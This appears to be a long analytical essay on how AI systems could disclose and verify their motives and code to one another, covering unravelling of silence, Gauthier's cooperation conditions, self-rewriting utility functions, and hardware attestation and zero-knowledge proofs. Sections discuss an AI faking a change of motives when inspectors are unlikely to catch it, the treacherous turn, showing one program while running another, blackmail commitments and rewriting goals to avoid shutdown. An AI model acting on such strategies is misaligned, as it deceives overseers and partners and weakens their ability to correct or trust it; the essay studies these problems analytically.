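| Share of agents able to disclose | What silence pays | Able agents that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
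| None | 0.50 | – |
| One in ten | 0.48 | 0 and 0.25 |
| Half | 0.39 | 0 and 0.25 |
| Nine in ten | 0.18 | 0 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

The row for half can be illustrated with ten agents, one able to disclose and one unable at each of five reliability levels. The five unable agents are silent, and their reliabilities add up to 2.5. The able agents at 0 and 0.25 are also silent, which brings the total to 2.75 across seven agents, an average of 0.39. The able agent at 0.25 gains by staying silent because it is grouped with agents that cannot disclose and whose reliability is higher on average.

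If nobody can yet make a neural network readable, AI systems are in the top row. Their silence is almost no evidence of their motives, because a trustworthy system would be just as silent as an exploiter. A few readable systems would not change this much by themselves. When one system in ten can disclose, an agent that stays silent loses only 0.02, and when half can, it loses about 0.11. Most of the pressure to disclose comes late, when few systems are still unable to do so.

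It could come sooner if partners can tell which systems are able to disclose. If one system shows that a particular design can be made readable, other systems of that design can no longer claim to be unable to disclose. Unravelling can then be complete among them, while systems of other designs still earn 0.5. An agent that could rewrite itself in a readable form, but hasn't, isn't strictly unable to disclose. Rewriting itself has drawbacks, and as these shrink, partners will read more into its silence.

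Silence also counts against agents that are unable to disclose. A fully reliable agent of this kind gets 0.5 when every agent is opaque and 0.18 when nine in ten can show what they are. It would gain 0.5 by becoming readable in the first case and 0.82 in the second. An agent that expects others to become readable therefore has a growing reason to invest in becoming readable too, provided it has something good to show.

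### Partners who are not suspicious enough

Unravelling also requires partners to draw an unfavourable conclusion from silence, and people often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information before a receiver chose an action. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they said they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

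So the senders who stayed silent understood their audience fairly well. A calculation with the original five agents shows how much credulous partners could protect an unreliable agent. Suppose the agents at 0 and 0.25 stay silent. Six partners in ten treat a silent agent as average and pay it 0.5, while the other four reason correctly and pay it 0.125. Silence then earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.35 on average, so the agent at 0.25 would lose by disclosing, even though disclosure is free and anyone can verify it.

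A person who makes a single large deal with an AI system may not get the kind of feedback the experiment provided until the deal has gone wrong, whereas a developer who tests thousands of copies can learn beforehand that silence is a bad sign. Peppet observes a similar imbalance in commerce. Insurers are sophisticated enough to hold silence against their customers, but many customers do not do the same to firms, so firms can obtain disclosures without having to make any themselves. AI systems that reason carefully might likewise press one another for disclosure while facing much less pressure from people.

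Even a careful partner may not know how bad a silent system could be. Peppet cites Alan Mathios's study of salad dressings sold before American law required nutrition labels. Makers of low-fat dressings labelled them, while makers of fattier ones did not. A shopper could infer that an unlabelled bottle contained more fat than the labelled ones, but not how much more, so very fatty dressings could pass for moderately fatty ones. An AI system's reliability cannot fall below zero, but the damage it could do by breaking an agreement has no obvious limit. A partner might refuse to deal with silent systems at all, or fail to distinguish the merely unreliable ones from the disastrous ones.

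The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. All partners like reliability, but they may disagree about an agent's goals. If an AI system favours one company over its competitor, publishing its goals would attract the favoured company as a partner but drive the competitor away. The system might prefer to leave both in doubt, even if it would be honest with either.

### Whether disclosure under pressure is voluntary

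In the example with a cost of 0.3, the agent at 0.75 received 0.5 while everyone was silent. By the end it had voluntarily disclosed and kept 0.45. It was better off before the fully reliable agent disclosed and made silence less valuable.

Peppet finds the same thing happening to people. An American car insurer offered customers up to 25 per cent off if they let it monitor their driving, and he asks how long it will be before refusing amounts to admitting that one drives badly. An executive at a company that was installing iris scanners in Leon, Mexico, expected everyone to join eventually. "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you," he said. Peppet argues that giving people control over their own information, as privacy lawyers have mostly tried to do, does not protect them here, because others can ask them to disclose it and draw conclusions if they refuse. He doubts that disclosure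 under such pressure is truly voluntary.

He admits that the harm is hard to define. One could answer that bad drivers have no right to keep their premiums low by hiding among good ones. He also expects privacy to unravel slowly and unevenly.

An AI system that values the privacy of its code at 0.3 behaves exactly like one that loses 0.3 by proving anything. It stays silent if its reliability is middling, and discloses if its reliability is high and others are disclosing. A right to refuse would not change these incentives. So a system may disclose without being content to be open, or stay silent without meaning harm. But a partner can't simply accept privacy as an excuse, because an exploiter would offer the same one.

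Peppet compares several rules that might relieve the pressure to disclose. A ban on asking does little, because those with good news volunteer it. A ban on telling can work. For example, American law forbids banks to publicise their examination reports, because depositors would otherwise abandon the weaker banks. But he thinks such bans would rarely be acceptable for individuals. He has more hope for bans on using the information, such as the 2008 American law that stops health insurers from acting on genetic tests. All of these rules require an authority that can bind both sides, and there may be no such authority when AI systems deal with each other.

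Shared norms against disclosure can help those who stay silent, even without an authority. Peppet describes a study of roughly 3,000 applicants to colleges that had made it optional to submit scores from the SAT, an American admissions test. Those with the highest scores submitted them. Black and female applicants were more likely than others to withhold theirs, even when the scores were reasonably good. The researchers suggested that many in these groups thought the test was unfair and had developed a norm against submitting scores. Peppet doubts that such norms will often survive where the information is worth a lot of money. The same doubt applies to AI systems if one could win valuable deals by disclosing when others do not.

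An agent could also arrange to be unable to disclose. Peppet mentions a proposal by James Miller and Lixin Gao that presidents keep encrypted diaries that they cannot open. The public could then infer nothing from a president's failure to produce the diary during a scandal. An AI system might similarly lock away part of its memory or code. This would work best if the system did so before it had anything to hide, or if its developers decided for it. If it did so just before a negotiation, partners could reasonably treat that as another form of silence. The system would also lose any deal that required disclosing the locked part.

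A system that wants some privacy may do better to disclose only what is relevant to a particular agreement. *Privacy and Markets* (2025), a law review essay, argues that some ignorance helps trade. A buyer who doesn't know a seller's politics can concentrate on quality and price, and has one less reason to distrust the seller. Trading partners have reason to assume the worst about an undisclosed fact only if it affects what they will get from the deal. If an AI system can prove that it will keep a particular agreement, its silence about everything else need not count against it.

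## When it pays an agent to change its own motives

An AI system might be able to make itself more reliable. The five agents in the unravelling example could not do this, just as Grossman's seller cannot add apples to a box he has already packed. An AI exploiter that keeps losing deals could turn itself into a conditional cooperator and would then have something worth disclosing. Whether it benefits depends on how well other agents can tell that it has changed.

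### Gauthier's condition

The philosopher David Gauthier worked out an answer for people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), a book arguing that moral principles are principles of rational choice. He starts with someone who cares only about her own gain, and asks what kind of chooser she would benefit from becoming. She can remain a "straightforward maximiser", who breaks agreements whenever that benefits her, or become a "constrained maximiser", who keeps reasonably fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too. These are, in effect, the exploiter and the conditional cooperator.

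Gauthier's argument works only if other people can see at least part of an agent's character, because otherwise they would treat her the same whichever character she chose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but people predict each other well enough to count as "translucent". Firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in public.

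Suppose that agents meet in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. A share *r* of them are conditional cooperators and the rest are exploiters. When two conditional cooperators meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a conditional cooperator meets an exploiter, the exploiter fools it with probability *q*, and otherwise both defect. With the usual payoffs, the four kinds of meeting are worth the following on average:

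| | Meets a conditional cooperator | Meets an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator gets** | 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* | 0 × *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − *q* |
| **Exploiter gets** | 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* | 1 |

Weighting each column by how common that partner is, a conditional cooperator gets 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* and an exploiter gets 1 + 2*rq*. The conditional cooperator does better if *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*, which is the same as

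*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

When half the population are conditional cooperators, an exploiter gains by becoming one only if *p* is more than three times *q*. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, the ratio is only 2, and conditional cooperators get 1.15 while exploiters get 1.30. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, conditional cooperators get 1.40 and exploiters get 1.10.

The condition is hardest to meet for the first agents to change, because they seldom meet anyone to cooperate with and often meet someone who might fool them:

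| Share of conditional cooperators | *p*/*q* must exceed | If *p* = 0.9, *q* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.43 |

The ratio must always be above 2, so agents with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3 never come out ahead, however many of them there are. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, they come out ahead once they make up more than an eighth of the population. A smaller group could come out ahead if its members met each other more often than they would by chance.

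Early adopters could also avoid the problem if exploiters never fooled them. DUPOC, which cooperates only on proof, is never fooled as long as its proof system is sound. When *q* is zero, a conditional cooperator gets 1 + *rp* and an exploiter gets 1, so even a tiny minority of conditional cooperators does better than the exploiters around it. Failing to recognize many trustworthy agents therefore only slows the spread of cooperation, whereas often being fooled by exploiters may prevent it from starting.

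An agent can raise *p* by making itself readable and lower *q* by getting better at reading others. By the formula, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.3*r* to a conditional cooperator's payoff, and lowering *q* from 0.3 to 0.1 adds 0.2(1 − *r*). When one agent in ten is a conditional cooperator, readability adds 0.03 and reading others adds 0.18. When nine in ten are, readability adds 0.27 and reading others adds 0.02. So the first conditional cooperators have more reason to get better at reading others than to make themselves readable, and this reverses as their numbers grow.

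Gauthier's model leaves out some possibilities, such as one conditional cooperator mistaking another for an exploiter and defecting on it. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the model to allow for accidental exploitation, but argued that a deeper problem remains, because Gauthier's argument may apply only to a single newcomer in a population of simple rule-followers who are not making the same choice. If everyone is choosing, *r* depends on what they choose. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, nobody gains by changing alone, whether everyone is an exploiter or everyone is a conditional cooperator. An AI system can use Gauthier's condition to decide what to become if the systems around it will stay as they are, but the condition doesn't predict which of these outcomes a population of self-modifying systems would reach.

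### Motives that show

The economist Robert Frank made a similar argument about human emotions in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). He points out that a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other. In his model, people come to have tastes, such as a conscience, that bind them to actions they would later find unattractive. They come to have these tastes because other people can see them, which helps in dealings that require trust.

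Visibility can restrain even someone who has no conscience. Capraro and Halpern (2016) suggest that people cooperate in experiments because they believe the other player might detect a decision to defect, for instance by sensing their guilt. Suppose A and B both intend to cooperate, but A considers defecting. B would notice with probability *t* and defect as well. A would get 3 if B didn't notice and 1 if B did, for an average of 3(1 − *t*) + *t* = 3 − 2*t*. If *t* is above one half, this is less than the 2 A gets when both cooperate, so A cooperates without any change of motive.

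In evolutionary models, motives spread when agents who have them earn higher payoffs and so leave more successors. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya published a model in which agents act on their own preferences, but the game's actual payoffs determine how many successors they leave. If agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which rules out mutual defection in the running example. Newcomers who cooperate only with their own kind would get 2 from each other and 1 from everyone else, and would gradually take over. If agents cannot see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and the only one in the example is mutual defection. For outcomes without randomised choices, these results mostly hold if agents see preferences almost always or almost never.

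The obvious objection is mimicry. Suppose cooperators all have some visible mark and cooperate with anyone who has it. An exploiter born with the mark gets 3 from each of them, where a cooperator gets 2, so marked exploiters multiply until the mark no longer predicts cooperation. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* concludes that physical signals that evolved to reveal behaviour cannot explain conditional cooperation. The paper also argues that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent. For example, if an agent that always does what its partner does meets one that always does the opposite, no pair of actions fits both descriptions. The programs discussed earlier avoid this problem because each has a limited search or some chance of stopping early, so it always produces an action. The paper's own model uses partial transparency, which is consistent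 and produces conditional cooperation.

Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin (2019) studied what happens when the ability to deceive evolves along with preferences. In their model, more sophisticated agents can sometimes deceive simpler ones about what they want, but they give up some payoff to be sophisticated. Heller and Mohlin found that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under some mild further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating, multiplied by the chance that deception works, is roughly less than the payoff given up for the extra sophistication. In the running example, an agent gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator. If sophistication takes 0.3 from its payoff and deception works half the time, a deceiver gains 0.5 on average, which is more than it gives up, and cooperation breaks down. If deception works a quarter of the time, the average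 gain is only 0.25 and cooperation survives.

Mimicry makes signals unreliable when they are easy to copy, but some signals are harder to copy. An exploiter could have a mark or a blush without the motive it indicates, because the two are separate. The code that determines an agent's choices is not separate from its motives. An exploiter that really ran a conditional cooperator's code would no longer be an exploiter, although it could still show one program and run another.

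Exploiters may survive even where a perfect test exists, if using the test lowers an agent's payoff, say by 0.1. Detecting an exploiter adds 1 to the agent's payoff, because it gets 1 by defecting instead of 0 by cooperating. Testing is therefore worthwhile only while exploiters make up more than a tenth of the population. Below that, cooperators do better to trust everyone, and exploiting them becomes advantageous again.

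### An AI that rewrites its utility function

Software might be able to change its own character at will, which people cannot do. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an artificial general intelligence would often have reason to rewrite its own utility function. In their opening story, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible reaches roughly human intelligence. Its programmers grow afraid of it and may switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but its future self would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

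The programmers then read about the "treacherous turn", in which an AI pretends to care about people until it is too strong for them to stop. In response, the AI refactors the code that determines its goals to make it easier for people to understand.

An agent can do better by its present goals if it gives them up, because its partners respond to its goals as well as its behaviour. An AI that wants paperclips might therefore get more of them by changing its goal than by changing only its behaviour. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and B can read A's utility function. A rewrites the function to subtract 1.5 whenever it defects on a partner that cooperates. Defecting on a cooperator is now worth 1.5 to A instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation. A therefore prefers to cooperate if B cooperates and to defect if B defects. If B is also a conditional cooperator,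 both can now cooperate. A then never incurs the penalty, and by its old utility function it gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

Miller and colleagues conclude that an AI should change its utility function only if it expects to do better by its present one. This will seldom happen unless the AI cares how other agents treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI might show them its code. A group of AI systems that wanted to reveal only their utility functions could submit their code to a shared program that keeps the rest private. Even an AI that hides its code reveals something about its goals through its actions, and it would have to act against its own interests to mislead observers. The argument therefore doesn't require full transparency, but it gives an AI no reason to make changes that other agents can't observe.

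The new motives don't have to be kind, either. Steve Omohundro made this point in 2008 with the example of an agent that adds to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and shows this to an opponent to deter an attack. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. If one would hate to receive less than $80 and the other can see this, the other will probably accept $20, but if both have this motive, neither gets anything. An AI could also become a better blackmailer by making itself want to carry out its threats, or a worse target for blackmail by making itself hate giving in. In the second case, it would have to define blackmail carefully enough that it could still buy a coffee from a seller who won't hand it over without payment.

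An agent can even use a true and readable motive to manipulate its enemies. In another example, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies visibly changes itself so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and so produce the paperclips it originally wanted.

An AI would probably not make itself honest about everything. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroy it if he knows it is weak, and only raid the fields if he is unsure. An AI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. Suppose the AI loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. An AI that cannot lie then loses 5 on average, while one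 that everybody knows might lie always loses 2. The AI would do better to make itself keep particular promises while remaining free to mislead others about its strength.

But once AI systems can make themselves honest, refusing to do so becomes suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that everyone knows would make you tell the truth. If you declined to cast it before a trial or a business negotiation, people would trust you less than if no such spell existed. An AI's ability to change itself also makes its reputation a weaker reason to trust it. An AI that has publicly broken a promise could win back its partners by rewriting itself, so it has less to lose by breaking the promise.

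### The conflict with the orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals. A highly intelligent system could, for example, have making paperclips as its only final goal. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the thesis, in which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, in which it need only be possible in some environment.

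They claim that goal rewriting conflicts with the strong version. If a paperclip maximiser were surrounded by powerful agents that could partly see its goals, and were intelligent enough to understand its position, it would give some weight to their goals and soon lose its pure desire for paperclips. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change, so the weak version still holds.

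This claim is narrower than it may appear. Bostrom wrote about what is possible "in principle", which fits the weak version of the orthogonality thesis better. The title of a January 2020 draft of the paper referred to a violation of the orthogonality thesis, and the published title narrowed this by adding the word "strong". The AI also adopts its new goals because they serve its old ones, so its original goal still affects which goals it ends up with. Miller and colleagues say their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the risks of such systems.

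They make a stronger claim about one kind of environment, in which many AI systems with the same technology compete for scarce resources, any slight disadvantage is fatal, and the systems do not coordinate to limit the competition. Each system could then gain slightly more resources by devoting more of its utility function to being a good ally or a poor target. Systems that did not do this would not survive, and the survivors might converge on nearly the same utility function, keeping almost nothing of their original goals. All the systems would prefer to agree on a limit. Partly visible goals would make such an agreement easier to police, but a system could still cheat by changing in a way only one neighbour could observe.

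### Whether it is cheaper to fake the change

Miller and colleagues accept that an AI would do even better if it could convince others that it had changed its motives when it hadn't. In the running example, an agent that wins trust with a false display gets 3, while a sincere one gets 2. If partners detect a fake with probability *s* and then defect, the faker gets 3 − 2*s* on average, so faking is worse than sincerity when *s* is above one half. If they can also punish the faker so that it gets 0 instead of 1, as programmers could by switching it off, the threshold falls to one third.

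The AI in the story considers pretending but decides against it because, at its current level of intelligence, the programmers would be too likely to catch it. A more capable AI facing the same programmers might decide otherwise, so the argument supports sincere change mainly where the inspectors are capable enough to catch the agent pretending. Among equally capable agents, Miller and colleagues expect agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and many AI systems to converge on utility functions that others can easily verify from their code. This is close to Hall's prediction, except that these systems would choose their goals partly because those goals are easy to check.

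### Whether the agent would act on its new motive

Suppose the AI has changed its motives, and its partner has trusted it and cooperated first. The AI could now defect and take the 3. Heath (1996) writes in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* that the most doubted part of Gauthier's programme is the idea that rational agents would adopt a disposition that constrains their later choices. Heath adds that Gauthier never specifies how they would do it.

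*Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) shows that the answer depends on what a disposition to cooperate is. It could be a permanent mechanism, such as a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that forces a person to cooperate whatever she wants at the time. Once her partner has cooperated, she would be better off without it, and she keeps the agreement only because she can't get rid of it. MacIntosh concludes that she has rationally arranged to behave irrationally. Alternatively, the disposition could be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh what she would gain by defecting. She then keeps the agreement because she wants to. MacIntosh thinks this second interpretation is better, although it means giving up Gauthier's claim that moral people act under a constraint.

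Philosophers care whether cooperating is rational and free, but a partner only needs to know that the agent will do it. Either a new preference or a mechanism that prevents defection would do, as long as it lasts. For a very capable agent, the new preference looks more durable. An AI that still wants to defect has a reason to get around whatever is stopping it, and is more likely to succeed the more capable it is, while an AI that has come to dislike defecting has a reason to stay that way. In the story by Miller and colleagues, the rewritten AI searches itself for anything its earlier self might have hidden to change it back. A mechanism could be equally reliable if it sat in a small routine that the rest of the agent could not alter.

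### How much of itself an agent would give up

An agent judges any new goal by the goals it already has. A paperclip maximiser that considers making thumbtacks instead will compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and will normally keep its current one. For this reason, Omohundro and Bostrom expected almost every kind of AI system to protect its final goals. Rewriting a goal to win trust is an exception, but an agent would change the goal only as far as this served the goals it already had.

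Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser could each secure 10 units of resources alone, or 30 together if they trusted each other. If both adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to the two products, and they split the resources equally, each original goal gets 15 units instead of 10, so both agents gain by their old standards. But if the thumbtack maximiser would settle for 12, the paperclip maximiser has no reason to offer more. If the alliance could secure only 18 units, an equal split would leave each goal with 9, so neither agent would change its utility function.

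For a single promise, the smallest sufficient change is a penalty slightly above 1 for breaking it. This leaves the agent as ruthless as before towards everyone else. It may not satisfy the partner either, if the partner can't foresee every way the agent could let it down. An agent that cares only about the terms of an agreement will look for gaps in them, while one that gives some weight to its partner's interests needs fewer terms. Narrow changes therefore suit simple deals that both sides can check, but long alliances probably require broader ones.

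Broad changes can take an agent further than it intended. Miller and colleagues imagine that the two allies, having adopted each other's goals, meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks, detests paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By the allies' new, shared standard, the extra thumbtacks from cooperation outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips after two voluntary changes, each an improvement by the standard it had at the time.

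It could have prevented this by including a rule in its first rewrite that any later change must also be better by its original goal. Its ally could accept that rule as long as any later change also had to be better by the shared goal. But the paperclip maximiser would be tempted to make it easy for its later self to change whenever that would produce more paperclips. The ally would then have little reason to trust it, because it might stop valuing thumbtacks at the next rewrite.

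## Checking that the code shown is the code that runs

In Tennenholtz's program game, a computer gives each program its partner's text and then runs that same text, so the code shown is the code that runs. Two AI systems that meet to make a deal have no such computer between them. An agent that receives a file must find out whether that file controls the other agent, and the theory of programs that read each other is little help with this.

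An exploiter would show one program and run another. Nisan Stiennon gives the simplest case in a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, a forum post about AI systems that use cryptography to cooperate. An AI copies DUPOC, the program that defects unless it can prove that its partner will cooperate, and presents the copy as its own code. The partner reads DUPOC and cooperates. The AI then defects and gets 3, while its partner gets 0. The partner's proofs about DUPOC were correct, but the AI's move didn't come from DUPOC. Honest agents then lose deals too, like the honest seller in the used-car example.

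Dai (2009) points out in *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that two agents can't cooperate if the check uses up more than they would gain by cooperating. Suppose B is certain to pass A's check, but there is still a chance *x* that the code it shows is false. A gets 2(1 − *x*) on average by cooperating and 1 from mutual defection, so the check is worth at most 1 − 2*x* to A. If one in ten of the agents that pass are fakes, A can give up at most 0.8 for the check. If half are fakes, the check is useless to A even if it takes no resources. When the gains from cooperating are larger, A can put more resources into checking, but a forger also has reason to put more effort into the fake.

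### Building a new machine together

Dai asked on a mailing list how superintelligences could prove their source code to each other, and quotes Tim Freeman's suggestion in reply. To convince B that it runs a program S, A agrees to let a new machine, A′, replace it. Both agents watch the construction of A′ and see that it runs S. A then gives all its resources to A′ and shuts down. B doesn't need to examine A's old code, because that code no longer controls anything.

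Two agents can use the same method to merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them with two companies. Merging spares companies some of the problems of trade, which include bargaining, enforcing contracts and not knowing what the other side knows, but the new company has to supervise people whose aims differ from its own. Two AI systems could build a third to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and would need to check it only during construction. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI runs, and suggested that any society of AI systems might merge into one for this reason.

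Each agent risks handing over its resources while the other holds back. The forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* proposes that they transfer everything gradually and then both shut down, but a commenter replied that either could cheat at the moment of shutdown. The agents can partly address the risk by designing the new machine to act as A would have alone if B fails to transfer, and as B would have alone if A fails to transfer. Neither agent then loses anything by transferring first.

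Joint construction lets both agents see what the new machine runs, if they can understand what they are watching and can trust the chips and tools they build with. It doesn't show what either agent has kept elsewhere. In the forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, one participant objected that an agent could secretly build a second successor or stay switched on, which would bring the old problem back in a new form. Another replied that a neutral site still helps because neither agent controls it, whereas an agent inspected at home controls its surroundings. The reply seems right about forging A′, but it doesn't address hidden resources.

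The agents also have to agree on a design. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) found that two AI systems that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into a system that meets those standards, yet agree to merge into one that doesn't. This could happen when two equally strong agents want a prize that can't be divided. Both might accept a machine that tosses a fair coin for it. But a machine that maximises a weighted average of their utilities is indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the prize to either agent if the weights are equal, and gives the prize to the same agent every time if they are even slightly unequal.

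Dai expected Freeman's process to require so many resources that even superintelligences might use it only when the stakes were high. A commenter answered that an agent could avoid rebuilding itself for every new partner if it already ran on hardware that could certify what software it was running. Hal Finney, who had built a system on such hardware, replied that he saw his system partly as a prototype for the day when "we are able to prove various aspects of our source code to one another".

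### Hardware that vouches for its software

Many server chips can now do something like this. They provide a *trusted execution environment*, a region of the machine that the hardware isolates so that not even the operating system can read or change what is in it. A distant partner can check what is running there by a procedure called remote attestation:

1. As the program loads, the hardware computes a measurement of it, a short fingerprint that would come out differently if anyone had changed the program.
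2. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, derives from a secret held in the machine itself.
3. The partner checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip. For NVIDIA's graphics processors, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), this means following a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA and asking whether the company has revoked any of them.
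4. The partner compares the fingerprint with the one it expects from the code it has read.

A large neural network runs mostly on graphics processors, so the partner needs a report from them as well as from the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines the two reports and encrypts the links between the chips.

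According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), if every check succeeds, the partner has evidence that the machine started with the approved software in a genuine environment. The strength of this evidence depends on the hardware and the company that made it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites published attacks on two of the main designs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Physical access to the machine weakens the evidence further. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting facts about large models, excludes physical attacks such as tapping the connection between processor and memory or swapping one graphics processor for another. A customer renting a machine from a reputable cloud company might accept that exclusion. But when an AI system negotiates with a rival, the rival may own the data centre, with years to work on the chips and a strong motive to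 do so. A manufacturer could also sign false reports for an AI it favoured. Stiennon suggests adding audits of chip factories and checkable proofs about chip designs, which would bring back much of the expense of joint construction.

Even perfect hardware doesn't stop the trick with DUPOC. The exploiter can load DUPOC into a genuine trusted environment, send its partner a true report of this, and then make its move from another machine. The partner can prevent this by accepting a move only if it is signed with a key that DUPOC created and keeps inside the environment. DUPOC then has sole authority to make the move, so it no longer matters whether DUPOC is the AI's "real" code. This works for deals that a small program can carry out by itself, such as a payment from an account that only the program can open. It doesn't work for a promise to leave the partner in peace for a century, because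 the AI itself has to keep that promise.

### Proving which model produced an output

A partner who doesn't trust the chip maker could ask for a cryptographic proof. The agent first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of its network's weights that it can't later match to different weights. With each output, it sends a proof that the committed network produced that output from the given input. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, the partner learns nothing else about the weights.

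*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such a proof works. The agent translates the network's computation into a very large set of equations and must convince its partner that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. Much of the work is proving that a long sum has a certain value. In a procedure called sumcheck, the partner sends a random challenge in each round and the agent must answer consistently, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false claim is almost certain to produce an inconsistent answer. The partner therefore does far less work than the agent. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance of a false proof passing in one recent system at about 1 in 2¹⁰³.

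Until recently, producing the proofs was impractical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a general-purpose compiler by Chen and colleagues took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model. A specialised system from 2024, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Solberg's system, Sable, proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor. He also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that works on a 400.7-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion parameters for each token.

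| System | Model | Proving time per token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' compiler | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 2,646 s | Yes |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 0.39 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.023 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 0.009 s | Yes |

The comparison is rough because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, whereas FlashProve by default checks only the token that follows a passage of text. Also, except in the first row, the times come from dividing the time for a whole pass by the number of tokens in it.

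Proving with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and the computing costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The ratio was far higher for zkGPT, an earlier system, which *zkComposer* (2026) timed at 147.7 seconds for a 64-token response that took under a tenth of a second to generate. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and judged the overhead to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use with the largest models. Sable and FlashProve make that judgement look too pessimistic, although neither is yet an ordinary commercial service.

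Agents could avoid most of the work by proving only a random sample of the computation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one with a 7-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampling to a 70-billion-parameter model, though in a single run. Sampling gives a partner a weaker guarantee, which might be enough for many small deals but seems a poor basis for a single enormous one.

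A proof of this kind requires a precisely defined calculation. Ordinary neural networks don't perform one, because their rounding errors vary with the hardware. Solberg therefore replaces the network with a version that uses only whole numbers. The two versions agree on the most likely next token 86.3 per cent of the time. An agent that wants to use such proofs has to run the whole-number version, so a partner who has studied only the original has studied a slightly different agent.

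The larger limitation is that the proofs don't show whether a network is trustworthy. An exploiter can commit to its weights, write "I will cooperate", and truthfully prove that those weights produced the sentence. To decide whether to believe it, the partner needs some understanding of the weights, and getting that is a separate problem. Once the partner trusts a particular network, though, the proofs let it confirm that later outputs come from the same one.

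### An arbitrator that all sides build

In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä proposes an arbitrator far more capable than the agents, which they could rely on instead of examining each other. It would judge promises but leave any punishment to others, and ideally it would have no goals of its own. If several agents of similar ability built it together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. AI laboratories might set one up in advance, or AI systems might do so soon after people start using them. An unusually credible agent might also act as arbitrator in return for security and resources.

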